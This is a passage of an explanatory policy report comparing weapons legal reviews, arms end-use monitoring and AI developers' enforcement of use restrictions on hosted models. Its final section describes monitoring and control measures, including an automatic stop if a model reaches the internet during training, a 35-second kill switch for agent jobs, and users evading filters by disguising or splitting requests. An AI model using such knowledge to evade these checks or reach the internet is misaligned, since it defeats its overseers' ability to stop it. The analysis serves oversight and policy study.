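He gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately when it travels slowly over stable ground in good weather, but does much worse when it travels fast over unstable ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they send the vehicle out only in suitable conditions.

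That checklist is hard to write because the two results cover too few conditions. Speed, ground and weather can each be good or bad, which makes eight combinations, and only two have been tested. The vehicle might work well at low speed in the rain, or rain alone might make it fail. Until someone tests the other six combinations, a careful reviewer would approve only slow travel over stable ground in good weather.

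The weather may also change after the vehicle has set off, so a commander who followed the checklist at noon could be breaking it by two o'clock. The approval would need another condition for that case, such as requiring the vehicle to stop firing until an operator takes over. Someone would also have to test whether the vehicle can detect rain.

### Updates after approval

A mortar shell will be much the same a year after it passes review, but software may change every month, so reviewers need to decide which software changes call for a new review.

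Buchan would require a new review after a material change. For example, a military program that defends its owner's computer network would need one if engineers modified it to pursue attackers into their own networks. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not require a new review. He therefore disagrees with Australia's plan to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives.

His rule would save a lot of work, but many small updates can add up to a material change. Suppose the version that passed review mistakes 1% of civilians for fighters, and each monthly update raises that rate by 0.1 percentage points. No single update looks important, but after a year the rate is 2.2%, more than twice what the reviewers approved. Engineers should therefore compare each update with the version that passed review, as well as with the previous month's version.

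It is also hard to tell in advance whether a change to a model is material. Engineers can see that a drone has become lighter, but after retraining a model they may have to rerun the tests to learn whether its behaviour has changed. The cheapest arrangement is probably to repeat the automated tests after every update and have lawyers review the model only if the results move beyond a fixed limit. The FDA approves similar change plans for medical devices.

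In Belgium, reviewers can also reconsider a weapon when new information might affect their advice, for example if they learn that an enemy has found a way to make the weapon's software mistake ambulances for tanks.

### Software that suggests targets

Many military AI systems only sort intelligence, track people or suggest targets, and a person decides whether to attack. Whether Article 36 covers such a system depends on whether it counts as a weapon or a means of warfare.

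Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system, because it runs without interruption from spotting a rocket to intercepting it. He classes three Israeli systems from the war in Gaza as means of warfare. Lavender marked people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identified buildings and other structures as targets, and Where's Daddy? tracked people to their homes. Humans made the final decisions, but the systems directly affected Israel's ability to attack. In his view, software that maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate would not count as a means of warfare.

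The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so software that suggests targets could fall outside its legal reviews if it is not an integral part of a weapon. Germany counts anything that directly influences offensive or defensive abilities as a means of warfare, and its reviewers may consider products that also have civilian uses. The same language model might therefore need a legal review in Germany but not in the United States.

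Reviewers would also have to consider what the model is used for. An army could use the same model both to order spare parts and to rank people as targets, but only the ranking would clearly call for a weapons review.

Where an army uses the software can matter as much as its accuracy. If a system marks 99% of fighters and 1% of civilians as fighters, then in a town of 10,000 people with 100 fighters, it marks 99 fighters and 99 civilians. Half of the people on its list are civilians. If the army used the same system near a front line, where 9,000 of 10,000 people were fighters, the list would contain 8,910 fighters and 10 civilians.

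A reviewer could limit the system to areas where most people are fighters, or require human analysts to check every name. The second condition works only if the analysts have enough time. If the system produces 480 names a day, three analysts working eight hours each can spend three minutes on each name, which may be too little to find out whether someone is a fighter.

Buchan would also attach conditions to Where's Daddy? because strikes on homes are likely to hurt relatives and neighbours. Before each attack, commanders would have to estimate the harm to civilians and consider waiting until fewer people were nearby, or using a smaller or more precise weapon. But the law of war already requires commanders to take these precautions, so the conditions would serve mainly as a reminder. A stricter reviewer could forbid strikes on homes when the target is a low-ranking fighter.

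### The Pentagon's extra review

The Pentagon has an additional approval process for some autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, a policy it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

These weapons still need the ordinary legal review. Under the 2023 text, they also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of the three are always the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's policy chief. The third is the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding.

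Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. This would partly solve the problem of the armed vehicle in the rain, since the vehicle would need a safe response when its surroundings changed.

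After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work and test any new behaviour the change makes possible. A modified weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. This list is a useful model for an AI certificate because it covers changes in use as well as changes in software.

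Under the directive, human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks generally do not need the senior review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military needs. The Pentagon can also change the directive itself, because it is the Pentagon's own policy, like the cluster munition rule.

The definition excludes software such as Lavender if a person makes the final choice, even if that person nearly always accepts the software's suggestion. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Developers have a reason to prefer a narrow definition, since products outside it avoid two rounds of approval by senior officials.

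### What governments decided in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. A group of government experts agreed on its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The treaty's 128 members then held a conference in Geneva to decide what to do next.

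On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons. It postponed deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented formal negotiations on a treaty. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) names only Russia as blocking them.

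The conference decides by consensus, so a few members can block a proposal that most support. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

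GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the group of experts, shows what an agreement might contain. It would forbid the use of autonomous weapons whose effects commanders cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also calls on states to review whether the use of an autonomous weapon would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances", the same wording as Article 36. States should repeat the review if a modification significantly changes the weapon's effects or how it finds and attacks targets.

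The draft lists conditions that commanders could apply to nearly any autonomous weapon. Commanders should limit the types of target, the length of the operation, the area and the number of attacks that the weapon can make on its own. They should be able to switch it off in time, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human. If an army let a drone attack only tanks, in a valley 5 kilometres long, for two hours and no more than three times, those conditions would limit the damage that even a serious software mistake could cause.

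These limits let reviewers rely less on predictions. They do not need to know exactly how the software would behave in a city if the drone cannot reach one. But somebody still has to choose the right valley, and a refugee convoy may enter it after the drone takes off.

The draft encourages states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, but it would not create an international body to check the reviews. The experts agreed to its wording provisionally and may change it before they finish in 2028. Until then, each state will continue to judge its own weapons under existing law.

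### Where the orders stop

Conditions on weapons are workable mainly because the reviewer and the soldier answer to the same minister. The minister can put a condition into an order, pay for the training and punish people who disobey. In the Netherlands, the Chief of Defence both chairs the commission that recommends the conditions and issues the directives that carry them out. A private company has no such authority over soldiers. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models illustrates this.

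A shared chain of command does not guarantee that people will follow the conditions. Commanders may ignore a rule if following it would lose them a battle, and the Pentagon dropped its 1% limit when it wanted to keep its older munitions. But if a mortar crew breaks the 300-metre rule, its commanders know who was responsible and can act.

The rule loses this support when weapons move between armies, even friendly ones. Belgium has a quick procedure for when its forces need another state's weapons or ammunition during an operation and the full commission cannot meet in time. Belgian legal advisers then assess whether the law forbids any of the uses, because allies may have joined different treaties or interpret the same treaty differently. Norway's reviewers also consider this problem.

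If the Dutch army lent its mortar shells to Belgian troops, the 300-metre rule would not bind the troops as an order, because the Dutch minister does not command them. The Dutch could explain the rule, and the Belgian commanders could adopt it. If the Netherlands sold the shells to a government farther away, it would have to rely on the buyer's promise to follow the rule.

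## Do end-use conditions on transferred arms hold?

End-use conditions are promises a government makes when it receives weapons from another country. They cover what it may use the weapons for, who may have them and how securely it must store them. The supplier has to check whether the recipient keeps these promises and decide what to do if it doesn't.

Suppliers are fairly good at controlling who receives a weapon next, at least when the owner asks permission to transfer it, but much worse at finding out how the owner uses it. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, the world's largest supplier. It transferred a record $117.9 billion in military equipment, services and activities in fiscal year 2024, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

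### What the buyer promises

Suppose a government wants to buy 200 portable anti-tank missiles from the United States. The contract, called a letter of offer and acceptance, includes the end-use conditions. Under the U.S. Code's *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, the United States may not sell the missiles until the buyer has agreed to three of these conditions.

| Condition | What the buyer promises | Example of a breach |
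|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To use the missiles only for the purposes for which the United States supplied them | Firing them at a peaceful protest |
| Onward transfer | Not to let anyone else own or hold them without American consent | Selling 20 of them to a neighbouring country |
| Security | To protect them about as well as the United States would | Keeping them in an unlocked shed |

The buyer must also let American officials observe how it uses the missiles, according to *Golden Sentry End-Use Monitoring Program* by the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the part of the Pentagon that administers these sales.

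Unless the contract sets a narrower limit, the purpose condition lets the buyer use the missiles for any purpose listed in American law, including internal security and legitimate self-defence. Most governments describe their wars as self-defence, so a buyer could fight almost anyone and still claim to have met the condition. The buyer's own weapons review may have set stricter conditions, but the United States does not enforce those.

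### Permission to pass weapons on

A few years later, the buyer decides to give 20 of its missiles to an ally. It must first get written consent from the State Department. DSCA's *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of the Pentagon's manual on arms transfers, requires the buyer's request to describe the missiles, name the proposed recipient, give the reason for the transfer and identify any middleman. For significant military equipment, the request must also include the serial numbers.

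An ally receiving arms must make its own promises about their use, transfer and security. An official who can bind the whole government, usually someone in the foreign ministry, must sign them. If the recipient is a private company, the government with legal authority over it must give assurances too.

The President may consent to the transfer only if the United States would itself supply the missiles to the ally. Without this rule, a country that the United States refused to arm could buy the same weapons second-hand. For significant weapons, the new owner must also promise the United States in writing not to pass them on without consent, unless someone has first made them unusable. The condition can therefore bind several successive owners of a missile, and the United States doesn't have to rely on the first owner to enforce it against the second.

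Congress can block the largest transfers. The President must notify it of any transfer of major equipment that originally cost at least $14 million, or of other items that originally cost at least $50 million, with higher limits for close allies. If the missiles cost $200,000 each, the 20 would total $4 million, so the State Department could approve the gift without giving Congress a chance to object.

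The United States has less control over parts. A country that builds less sensitive American components into its own weapons can send those weapons to a NATO member or certain other allies without asking permission. It only has to notify the United States within 30 days.

### End-user certificates and the Arms Trade Treaty

Many other suppliers rely on an end-user certificate, a document in which the buyer states who will use the weapons and promises not to re-export them without permission. A certificate can be forged, and a buyer can sign a genuine one and ignore it.

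The German gunmaker Heckler & Koch sold G36 rifles to Mexico in the late 2000s. The paperwork ruled out several violent Mexican states as destinations, but thousands of the rifles went there. In 2019 a court in Stuttgart convicted two former employees and ordered the company to give up €3.7 million, but the court had no power to take the rifles back from the Mexican police.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires its members to try to prevent diversion, which generally means weapons reaching people or being put to uses that the supplier did not authorise. Under Article 11, an exporting government must assess this risk before it approves a sale. It can ask for more documents, work with the buyer to improve security, or refuse. If a member discovers a diversion, it must take appropriate measures, which may include warning other countries and investigating.

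The Arms Trade Treaty has more than 110 members but no inspectors, so each government judges for itself what measures against diversion are appropriate under Article 11. That article covers weapons from rifles to warships but not ammunition. Russia never signed the treaty. The United States signed in 2013 but did not ratify it, and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to join.

### Counting the missiles

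After American weapons arrive, military staff at the local American embassy check on them. Under routine monitoring, which applies to almost all transferred items, staff must look at some American-supplied item at least once a quarter. They usually do this while visiting a base for another reason. GAO describes one official who noticed markings on some vehicles that suggested the recipient had given them to a unit the United States had not authorised.

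The most sensitive items get enhanced monitoring. These include equipment that would reveal valuable technology or codes, and weapons that a terrorist could easily carry and hide, such as shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. American inspectors normally certify the storage site before delivery. Embassy staff then inspect the site every year and check each item by its serial number. One official told GAO that he looked at the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for tampering.

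Checking every serial number takes time, but a small sample could easily miss a theft. Suppose that 4 of the 200 missiles have disappeared and staff ask to see 20 serial numbers, chosen at random. The chance that none of the four is among them is:

> (180 × 179 × 178 × 177) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 65%

If staff check all 200, they will find that four are missing.

DSCA also sends its own teams to assess how well embassy staff and recipients follow the rules. The recipient usually learns of these visits months ahead, which gives it time to replace a broken lock. But if it has sold a missile, it can't show the team one with the right serial number.

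Embassy staff often cannot visit weapons in a war zone, so in 2022 DSCA began to allow recipients in hostile areas to count sensitive weapons themselves. American officials record every serial number before the weapons enter the area, and the recipient then sends in inventories or barcode scans. The database marks these items "Observed by Partner Nation". The weakness is that a recipient that has lost a missile through carelessness has to report itself, though without self-reporting there may realistically be no count at all.

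More staff and more frequent checks can improve weapons tracking even during a war. The Intercept (2025) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general criticised the tracking of sensitive weapons in Ukraine in early reviews, but found marked improvement in later ones, after the United States expanded its monitoring.

Record-keeping can also fail in peacetime. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that American staff had not correctly carried out and documented the required checks in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Paraguay and Uruguay between 2018 and 2022. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) covers a similar audit, in which auditors warned that enemies in the region could acquire sensitive weapons and learn how they worked. Without these checks, the United States may not find out if a weapon goes missing, though a missed check doesn't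 mean that one has.

### Losing future supplies

The main penalty for breaking a promise is losing future supplies. It applies to a "substantial" violation, meaning one that involves large quantities or has grave consequences. Either the President or Congress can decide that a country has committed one. Supplies can resume after the President determines that the violation has stopped and accepts the country's assurances that it won't happen again.

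Under the U.S. Code, misuse carries heavier penalties than the other two kinds of violation. For any of the three, a country can lose American credit and loan guarantees for buying weapons, but only misuse also stops cash sales and the delivery of weapons already ordered. This provision would not stop a country that resold its missiles without permission from buying more with cash. Even after misuse, the President can let cash sales continue by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm American security, though Congress can overrule that decision.

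How well this deters a buyer depends on the chance that the supplier will act. Let G be what the buyer would gain from breaking its promise, L what it would lose if the supplier cut it off, and p the chance that the supplier discovers the violation and does so. A buyer that thinks only about money will keep its promise if:

> p × L > G

Suppose a government could earn $20 million by secretly reselling its missiles, and losing American parts and future sales would cost it $500 million. Keeping its promise not to resell is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is more than 4%. A penalty this large can deter resale even if the supplier catches few violations, but only if the buyer believes the supplier would impose it.

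### What happened to 158 incidents

GAO's September 2025 study gives the best public account of how American officials respond to possible violations. The auditors studied transfers between governments, and incidents that officials had identified, investigated or reported to Congress from January 2019 to February 2025. They read agency records and visited five countries. They also examined 12 incidents closely and met embassy staff responsible for 10 of them. They chose the 12 for variety, so the results can't be generalized to the rest.

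DSCA keeps a list of possible violations, which contained 158 incidents in February 2025. In one case from January 2023, a foreign government had moved American vehicles between its own units. The State Department asked the embassy for information, read the agreements and consulted its lawyers. By March it had concluded that the move was not a violation, but still wanted the government to correct it.

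The list also omits three incidents that, GAO found, people had reported directly to the State Department, as well as any violations that nobody has noticed. The true number of violations could be higher or lower than 158.

The State Department is responsible for investigating, but the list often doesn't show what it did.

| | Open | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some information about the investigation | 20 | 62 | 82 |
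| No information about the investigation | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Total | 53 | 105 | 158 |

Of the 62 closed cases with some information, 30 had no clear finding, so an official who consulted the list could learn the department's conclusion in only 32 of the 105 closed cases. Of the 53 open cases, 23 had been with the department for more than three years.

Some of the neglected cases look serious. In April 2022 the department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The list gave the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed in 2024, but the responsible official told GAO he had never investigated it. Another official could not remember an alleged transfer of a military vehicle to a terrorist organisation, although the case was still open.

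Part of the problem is that embassy staff don't know what to report. The Pentagon's manual requires them to report every potential violation immediately. State Department officials told GAO they don't expect to hear about every infraction, but they disagreed about which ones matter. One thought embassy staff could deal with a hole in a fence themselves, while another wanted to know about any failure to meet the security rules. A Pentagon official said staff may also avoid reporting badly stored night-vision devices because a report could damage relations with the recipient.

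Since 2019 the State Department has reported three violations to Congress. In one, the recipient had not properly secured American equipment. The other two were in one country, where a hostile armed group was operating American vehicles. The department spent 30 weeks on the second of these two cases before reporting it.

The department judged that none of the three was substantial, although its officials admit that this judgment is subjective. GAO's *Human Rights* (2025), published five months earlier, describes a 2021 transfer of vehicles by the Central African Republic as a substantial violation that the department had reported. If this transfer was one of the three, GAO's two accounts differ on how serious it was.

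While the 12 sampled incidents were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 countries involved. These approvals didn't necessarily reward broken promises, since at least one of the incidents turned out not to be a violation, and stopping all sales after every allegation would punish many innocent buyers. More troubling, the State Department could document its findings or actions in only two of the 12 cases, so officials considering the next sale would have had no written conclusion to read for the other ten.

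The department does sometimes impose a penalty. After it confirmed one unauthorised transfer, which was not among the 12, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars planned for it. In another case, it confirmed that a country had moved American-supplied fighter jets to bases the United States had not approved, and wrote to its government.

GAO made six recommendations, including written rules on which incidents to report and how quickly to investigate them. The State Department accepted all six, but GAO still lists every one as open.

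### Having a weapon and using it

The yearly count can show which missiles a government still has, but not whom it fired the others at. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) reports that, according to Pentagon officials, their monitoring programme was designed to check whether recipients still had the equipment and had protected it properly, not to verify how they used it.

That study looked at Jeeps the Pentagon had given to Guatemala. In one case, the Pentagon determined that Guatemalan officials had used them to intimidate American embassy staff. An inspector who checked the serial numbers the next day could have found every Jeep in the right place and nothing wrong.

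Commercial sales have the same gap. Officials told GAO in 2025 that neither the Pentagon's programme nor the State Department's was intended to monitor how weapons are used, including whether they are used to violate human rights. The officials had not investigated reports that military police in Honduras injured and killed civilians with American rifles.

American law punishes misuse most severely, but the regular checks concentrate on the other two promises because those are easier to verify. One person can count missiles in a depot, but finding out whether a strike was lawful self-defence may require witnesses, weapon fragments and knowledge of what the commander believed at the time. Much of this information comes from outsiders. Officials learned of 12 of the 158 incidents from news reports or social media.

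Since late 1999, American weapons contracts have had to reserve the United States' right to verify credible reports of misuse. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) can also order a special inspection if intelligence suggests a problem. In 2023, the State Department created a process for responding to reports that foreign forces had harmed civilians with American weapons. By December 2024, the department had received 617 reports but had not completed an investigation of any that it considered credible. The process did not accept reports from outside the American government.

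In 2022 GAO asked the Pentagon to evaluate whether its programme gave reasonable assurance that recipients used equipment only as intended. As of December 2025, officials were still working with the State Department to set up a study.

Even perfect monitoring would not have helped in one of the 12 sampled cases. DSCA had reported that a country might be using an American-supplied aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department decided that this was not a violation because the contract had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use, and it told the embassy to clarify them.

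GAO doesn't identify the aircraft or give the contract's terms, but an example shows how this could happen. Suppose a contract allows a plane to be used "for surveillance". A government that uses it to follow opposition politicians can claim to be doing just that. If the contract instead allows the plane to fly only over the sea, to look for smugglers, an inspector can compare the flight records with a map. The buyer could still falsify the records, but flying the plane anywhere else would break the contract.

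### Blue Lantern

Companies also sell weapons directly to foreign buyers, under licences from the State Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* explains that the department monitors these sales through its Blue Lantern programme, while the Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers sales by the government. Blue Lantern staff may check a buyer before the department grants a licence, before the goods leave or after they arrive. They try to establish whether the buyer is genuine and what has happened to the goods.

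The department closed more than 350 cases in the 2025 fiscal year and found 27% of them unfavourable, according to a summary of its annual report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The most common reason was refusal to cooperate.

| Cause of an unfavourable finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 55 |
| Damaging information about the foreign party, or an unreliable one | 29 |
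| No confirmation that the party ordered or received the goods | 20 |
| No confirmation that the party existed | 9 |
| No secure storage | 5 |

These add up to 118, but 27% of 350 is only about 95, so some cases probably had more than one cause.

An unfavourable finding does not prove a violation, so the 27% figure is not the share of American commercial arms sales in which buyers break the conditions. A company that refuses to answer questions may have sold the goods to someone else, or it may just dislike questions from a foreign government. If staff discover before a sale that the buyer doesn't exist, they can refuse the licence and prevent the transfer.

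The department also chooses what to check based on risk. The U.S. Code's *End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles and Defense Services* requires it to use standards for identifying high-risk exports. Staff compare the names on applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entities to decide whom to check.

Suppose that there are 10,000 sales. Of these, 1,000 are high-risk and 30% of them have a problem, while only 1% of the other 9,000 do. If staff check 300 high-risk sales, they can expect about 90 unfavourable findings, or 30%. But the true rate for all sales is:

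> (1,000 × 30% + 9,000 × 1%) ÷ 10,000 = 3.9%

The error could also go the other way if the worst buyers were careful to stay off the watch list.

Year-to-year changes are hard to interpret for the same reason. The unfavourable rate rose from 16.7% to 50% in South and Central Asia and fell from 41.4% to 22% in Europe. South and Central Asia accounted for only 4% of the roughly 390 checks the department began that year, or about 16, so a few cases could explain the rise there. Staff may also have chosen different kinds of buyers to check.

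To estimate the overall rate, the department could check a few hundred randomly chosen sales as well as the suspicious ones. If it found problems in 12 of 300 random sales, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was between about 2% and 7%, although those checks would still miss most misuse.

War also disrupts Blue Lantern checks. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the department suspended routine checks there and consulted the Ukrainian embassy in Washington to verify sales, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*. In-country checks resumed the following fiscal year but included few site visits.

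### Swiss ammunition, German inspections and altered launchers

Some end-use conditions have held. In 2022 Germany wanted to send Ukraine about 12,000 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for Gepard anti-aircraft guns. Germany had promised when it bought the ammunition not to re-export it without Swiss permission. Switzerland refused more than once, because its law bars arms exports to countries at war and its neutrality requires it to treat both sides alike. It also stopped Denmark from sending Swiss-made armoured vehicles.

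Germany kept its promise, even though it strongly disagreed and Switzerland could not physically stop a German shipment. Germany is a democracy that trades closely with Switzerland, and openly breaking the agreement would have made other suppliers wary of German promises. A government already under an arms embargo would have had much less to lose.

A supplier that enforces its conditions may lose customers to suppliers with fewer conditions. After the Swiss refusal, Germany ordered new Gepard ammunition from the manufacturer Rheinmetall, which set up production in Germany so that future supplies would not need Swiss consent. Swiss politicians have since argued over whether to loosen the rules.

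Germany decided in 2015 to introduce post-shipment inspections to check whether arms buyers keep their promises, and its officials made the first visit, to India, in 2017. Buyers of certain small arms outside the European Union, NATO and a few similar countries must agree in the end-user certificate to let German officials inspect the weapons on site, where they can compare them with the export records. Such an inspection of the Mexican police might have revealed that thousands of rifles had gone to the wrong states.

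These inspections are rare, and like the American ones they show where a rifle is but not how it has been used. Still, a buyer that has agreed to a visit knows it may have to produce the rifles and could lose future licences if it refuses.

The United States went further with the HIMARS rocket launchers it gave Ukraine in 2022. It feared that the war might widen if Ukraine used them to fire long-range missiles into Russia. Ukraine promised not to attack Russian territory with the launchers. In December 2022, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had also secretly altered them so that they could not fire such missiles, even ones Ukraine got from another country.

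If the report is right, a Ukrainian commander who wanted to break the limit would have needed engineers who could undo the changes, so the limit did not depend on Ukraine's promise, inspectors or any threat to cut off supplies. But the changes restricted what the launchers could do rather than what they were used for. The altered launchers could still fire shorter-range rockets across the border from nearby, and the United States had to rely on Ukraine's promise for those.

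The American government later changed its mind about the missiles themselves and sent Ukraine some in 2023. Ukrainian forces first fired them that October.

### What the supplier still controls

End-use conditions are enforceable partly because people can count weapons. A missile has a serial number and can be in only one place at a time. If another army captures it, people can use the number to identify which country lost it. Counting doesn't work as well for ammunition, because a buyer can claim to have fired rounds that it sold.

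Someone also has to be able to inspect the weapons. Suppliers' inspectors have no right to enter a foreign base without the buyer's permission, so suppliers get the buyer to agree to inspections before delivery, while they can still refuse to sell.

After delivery, the supplier's main power over the buyer is its ability to withhold future supplies and support. This threat is stronger for a fighter jet, which needs spare parts, repairs, software updates and new missiles for as long as it flies, than for a rifle, which can work for decades with little help.

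Even for complicated weapons, cutting off spare parts works slowly. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters in the 1970s, and the United States stopped supplying parts after the 1979 revolution. Iran lost the use of many of the jets but kept some flying for decades by taking parts from others in the fleet, making its own and buying them through smugglers. When the US Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had most of them destroyed to keep the parts from reaching Iran.

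The supplier must also be willing to carry out the threat. The United States arms other countries partly because it wants them to be strong, so cutting off an ally during a war could hurt American interests. A buyer that knows this may assume p is close to zero, whatever the contract says. The supplier then has to rely on limits built into the weapon, or on the buyer's wish to be trusted.

A buyer that secretly gives away 20 missiles has 20 fewer to fire or to show an inspector, but someone who passes on a copy of a model's weights still has the original.

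## How can a developer enforce use restrictions on a model it hosts?

Users access a hosted model through an account and don't receive its weights, so the developer can refuse a request, close an account or switch the model off for everyone.

These powers work well for deciding who may use a model and stopping misuse the developer has noticed, but are less useful for finding out why someone wants an answer. They can also fail against a powerful customer, as Anthropic discovered when it tried to keep two restrictions in its terms with the Pentagon.

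### From usage terms to the off switch

A developer's usage terms list what customers may not do with the model. The terms only give the developer grounds to act, so it needs other measures to enforce them.

| Measure | Condition it enforces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | For what: customers agree to avoid listed uses | A customer can agree and then ignore them |
| Identity checks | Who: only verified people or organisations get access | An approved user can misuse the model or lose the account to a thief |
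| Filters | For what and with which tools: software blocks forbidden requests or commands | A user can disguise a request or split it into harmless-looking parts |
| Monitoring | All three, usually after the fact: staff or software look for patterns across many requests | Someone has to recognise the pattern |
| Account bans | Who: the developer removes a known offender | The offender can open a new account or use another company's model |
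| Withdrawal | All three at once: nobody can use the model | Honest customers lose it too |

Developers have more control over tools that run on their own servers than over tools that their customers run. If a customer connects a hosted model to its own email system, the model only returns an instruction to send a message, and the customer's software sends it. The developer can stop the model from returning more instructions, but it cannot recall an email that has already been sent.

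A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, a power that arms suppliers usually lack over their weapons. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, a page in a software directory, OpenAI will retire an older security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber Preview, on 1 February 2027, and anyone still using it by then will have to switch. A developer could withdraw a dangerous model in the same way, but it needs narrower measures for everyday violations.

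Filters are narrower, but they make mistakes, and most users are honest. Suppose 100 requests in a million are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It will flag 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones. If the developer banned everyone whose request the filter flagged, about 99% of the bans would be mistakes.

### Approval by stage

A developer can set conditions on a model long before customers use it, as OpenAI does with its safety reviews between research, staff use and public release.

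日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection during research, and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Before staff use the model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it does what people intend) and then watches its behaviour closely. For public release, the company adds protection against misuse by customers and against misbehaviour on a much larger scale.

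OpenAI believes developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, before continuing it. A model's abilities can change during such a run, so a review at the start could be out of date by the end.

OpenAI has also built a way to stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent that acts once every five seconds can take seven more steps in that time, and 10,000 such agents can take 70,000. But deciding to stop may take much longer. OpenAI's August rules allow 30 minutes for checking a serious alarm, during which each agent could take 360 steps. The automatic stop avoids this delay when software can recognise the problem, such as an internet connection, but not when a person has to judge whether the model's behaviour is dangerous.

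Approval by stage is easier to enforce than most conditions of use because OpenAI employs the users in the first two stages and runs the computers in all three. The weakness is that OpenAI also conducts the reviews, and it loses money when a release is late.

### Approval by user

Developers can also give different people different versions of a model, or the same model with different filters. Three releases in 2026 illustrate the range.

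| Model | What the user must show | What access follows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Anthropic must select the organisation | Use of the model to secure software |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | No special approval | The full model for most requests and a weaker one for some |
| GPT-6 Cyber (November) | Membership of OpenAI's highest cybersecurity access programme, plus separate approval | A specialised model for finding flaws and checking repairs |

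Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. It later extended access to government partners. Selecting users keeps their number small, so there are fewer accounts to steal and fewer people to monitor. But it can leave out volunteers who maintain important software and are unknown to Anthropic.

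Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's safeguards diverted some requests to a weaker model. This is a sensible way to handle the filter's mistakes. A student whose innocent question sets off the filter gets a poorer answer instead of a refusal or a ban, and an attacker gets only the weaker model's help.

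OpenAI has put more effort into identity checks. In April 2026 it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme once they had verified themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the company's principle that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards".

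OpenAI refuses fewer requests from verified defenders but still prohibits some uses, including stealing passwords, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems without permission, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. By August the company had divided access into two tiers, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports.

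Identity checks justify weaker filters for verified users because a smaller share of their requests are malicious. In the earlier example, the filter stopped about 105 honest requests for every malicious one. If only ten in a million requests from verified defenders were malicious, the same filter would stop more than 1,000 honest requests for every malicious one. The developer might reasonably relax the filter for these users.

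GPT-6 Cyber has the strictest access rules of OpenAI's models. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company released it on 5 November 2026 to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if misused. An organisation needs access to the higher tier, Daybreak Red, and further approval for this model. It must also enforce multi-factor authentication, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in, and single sign-on, so that it can remove a departing employee's access.

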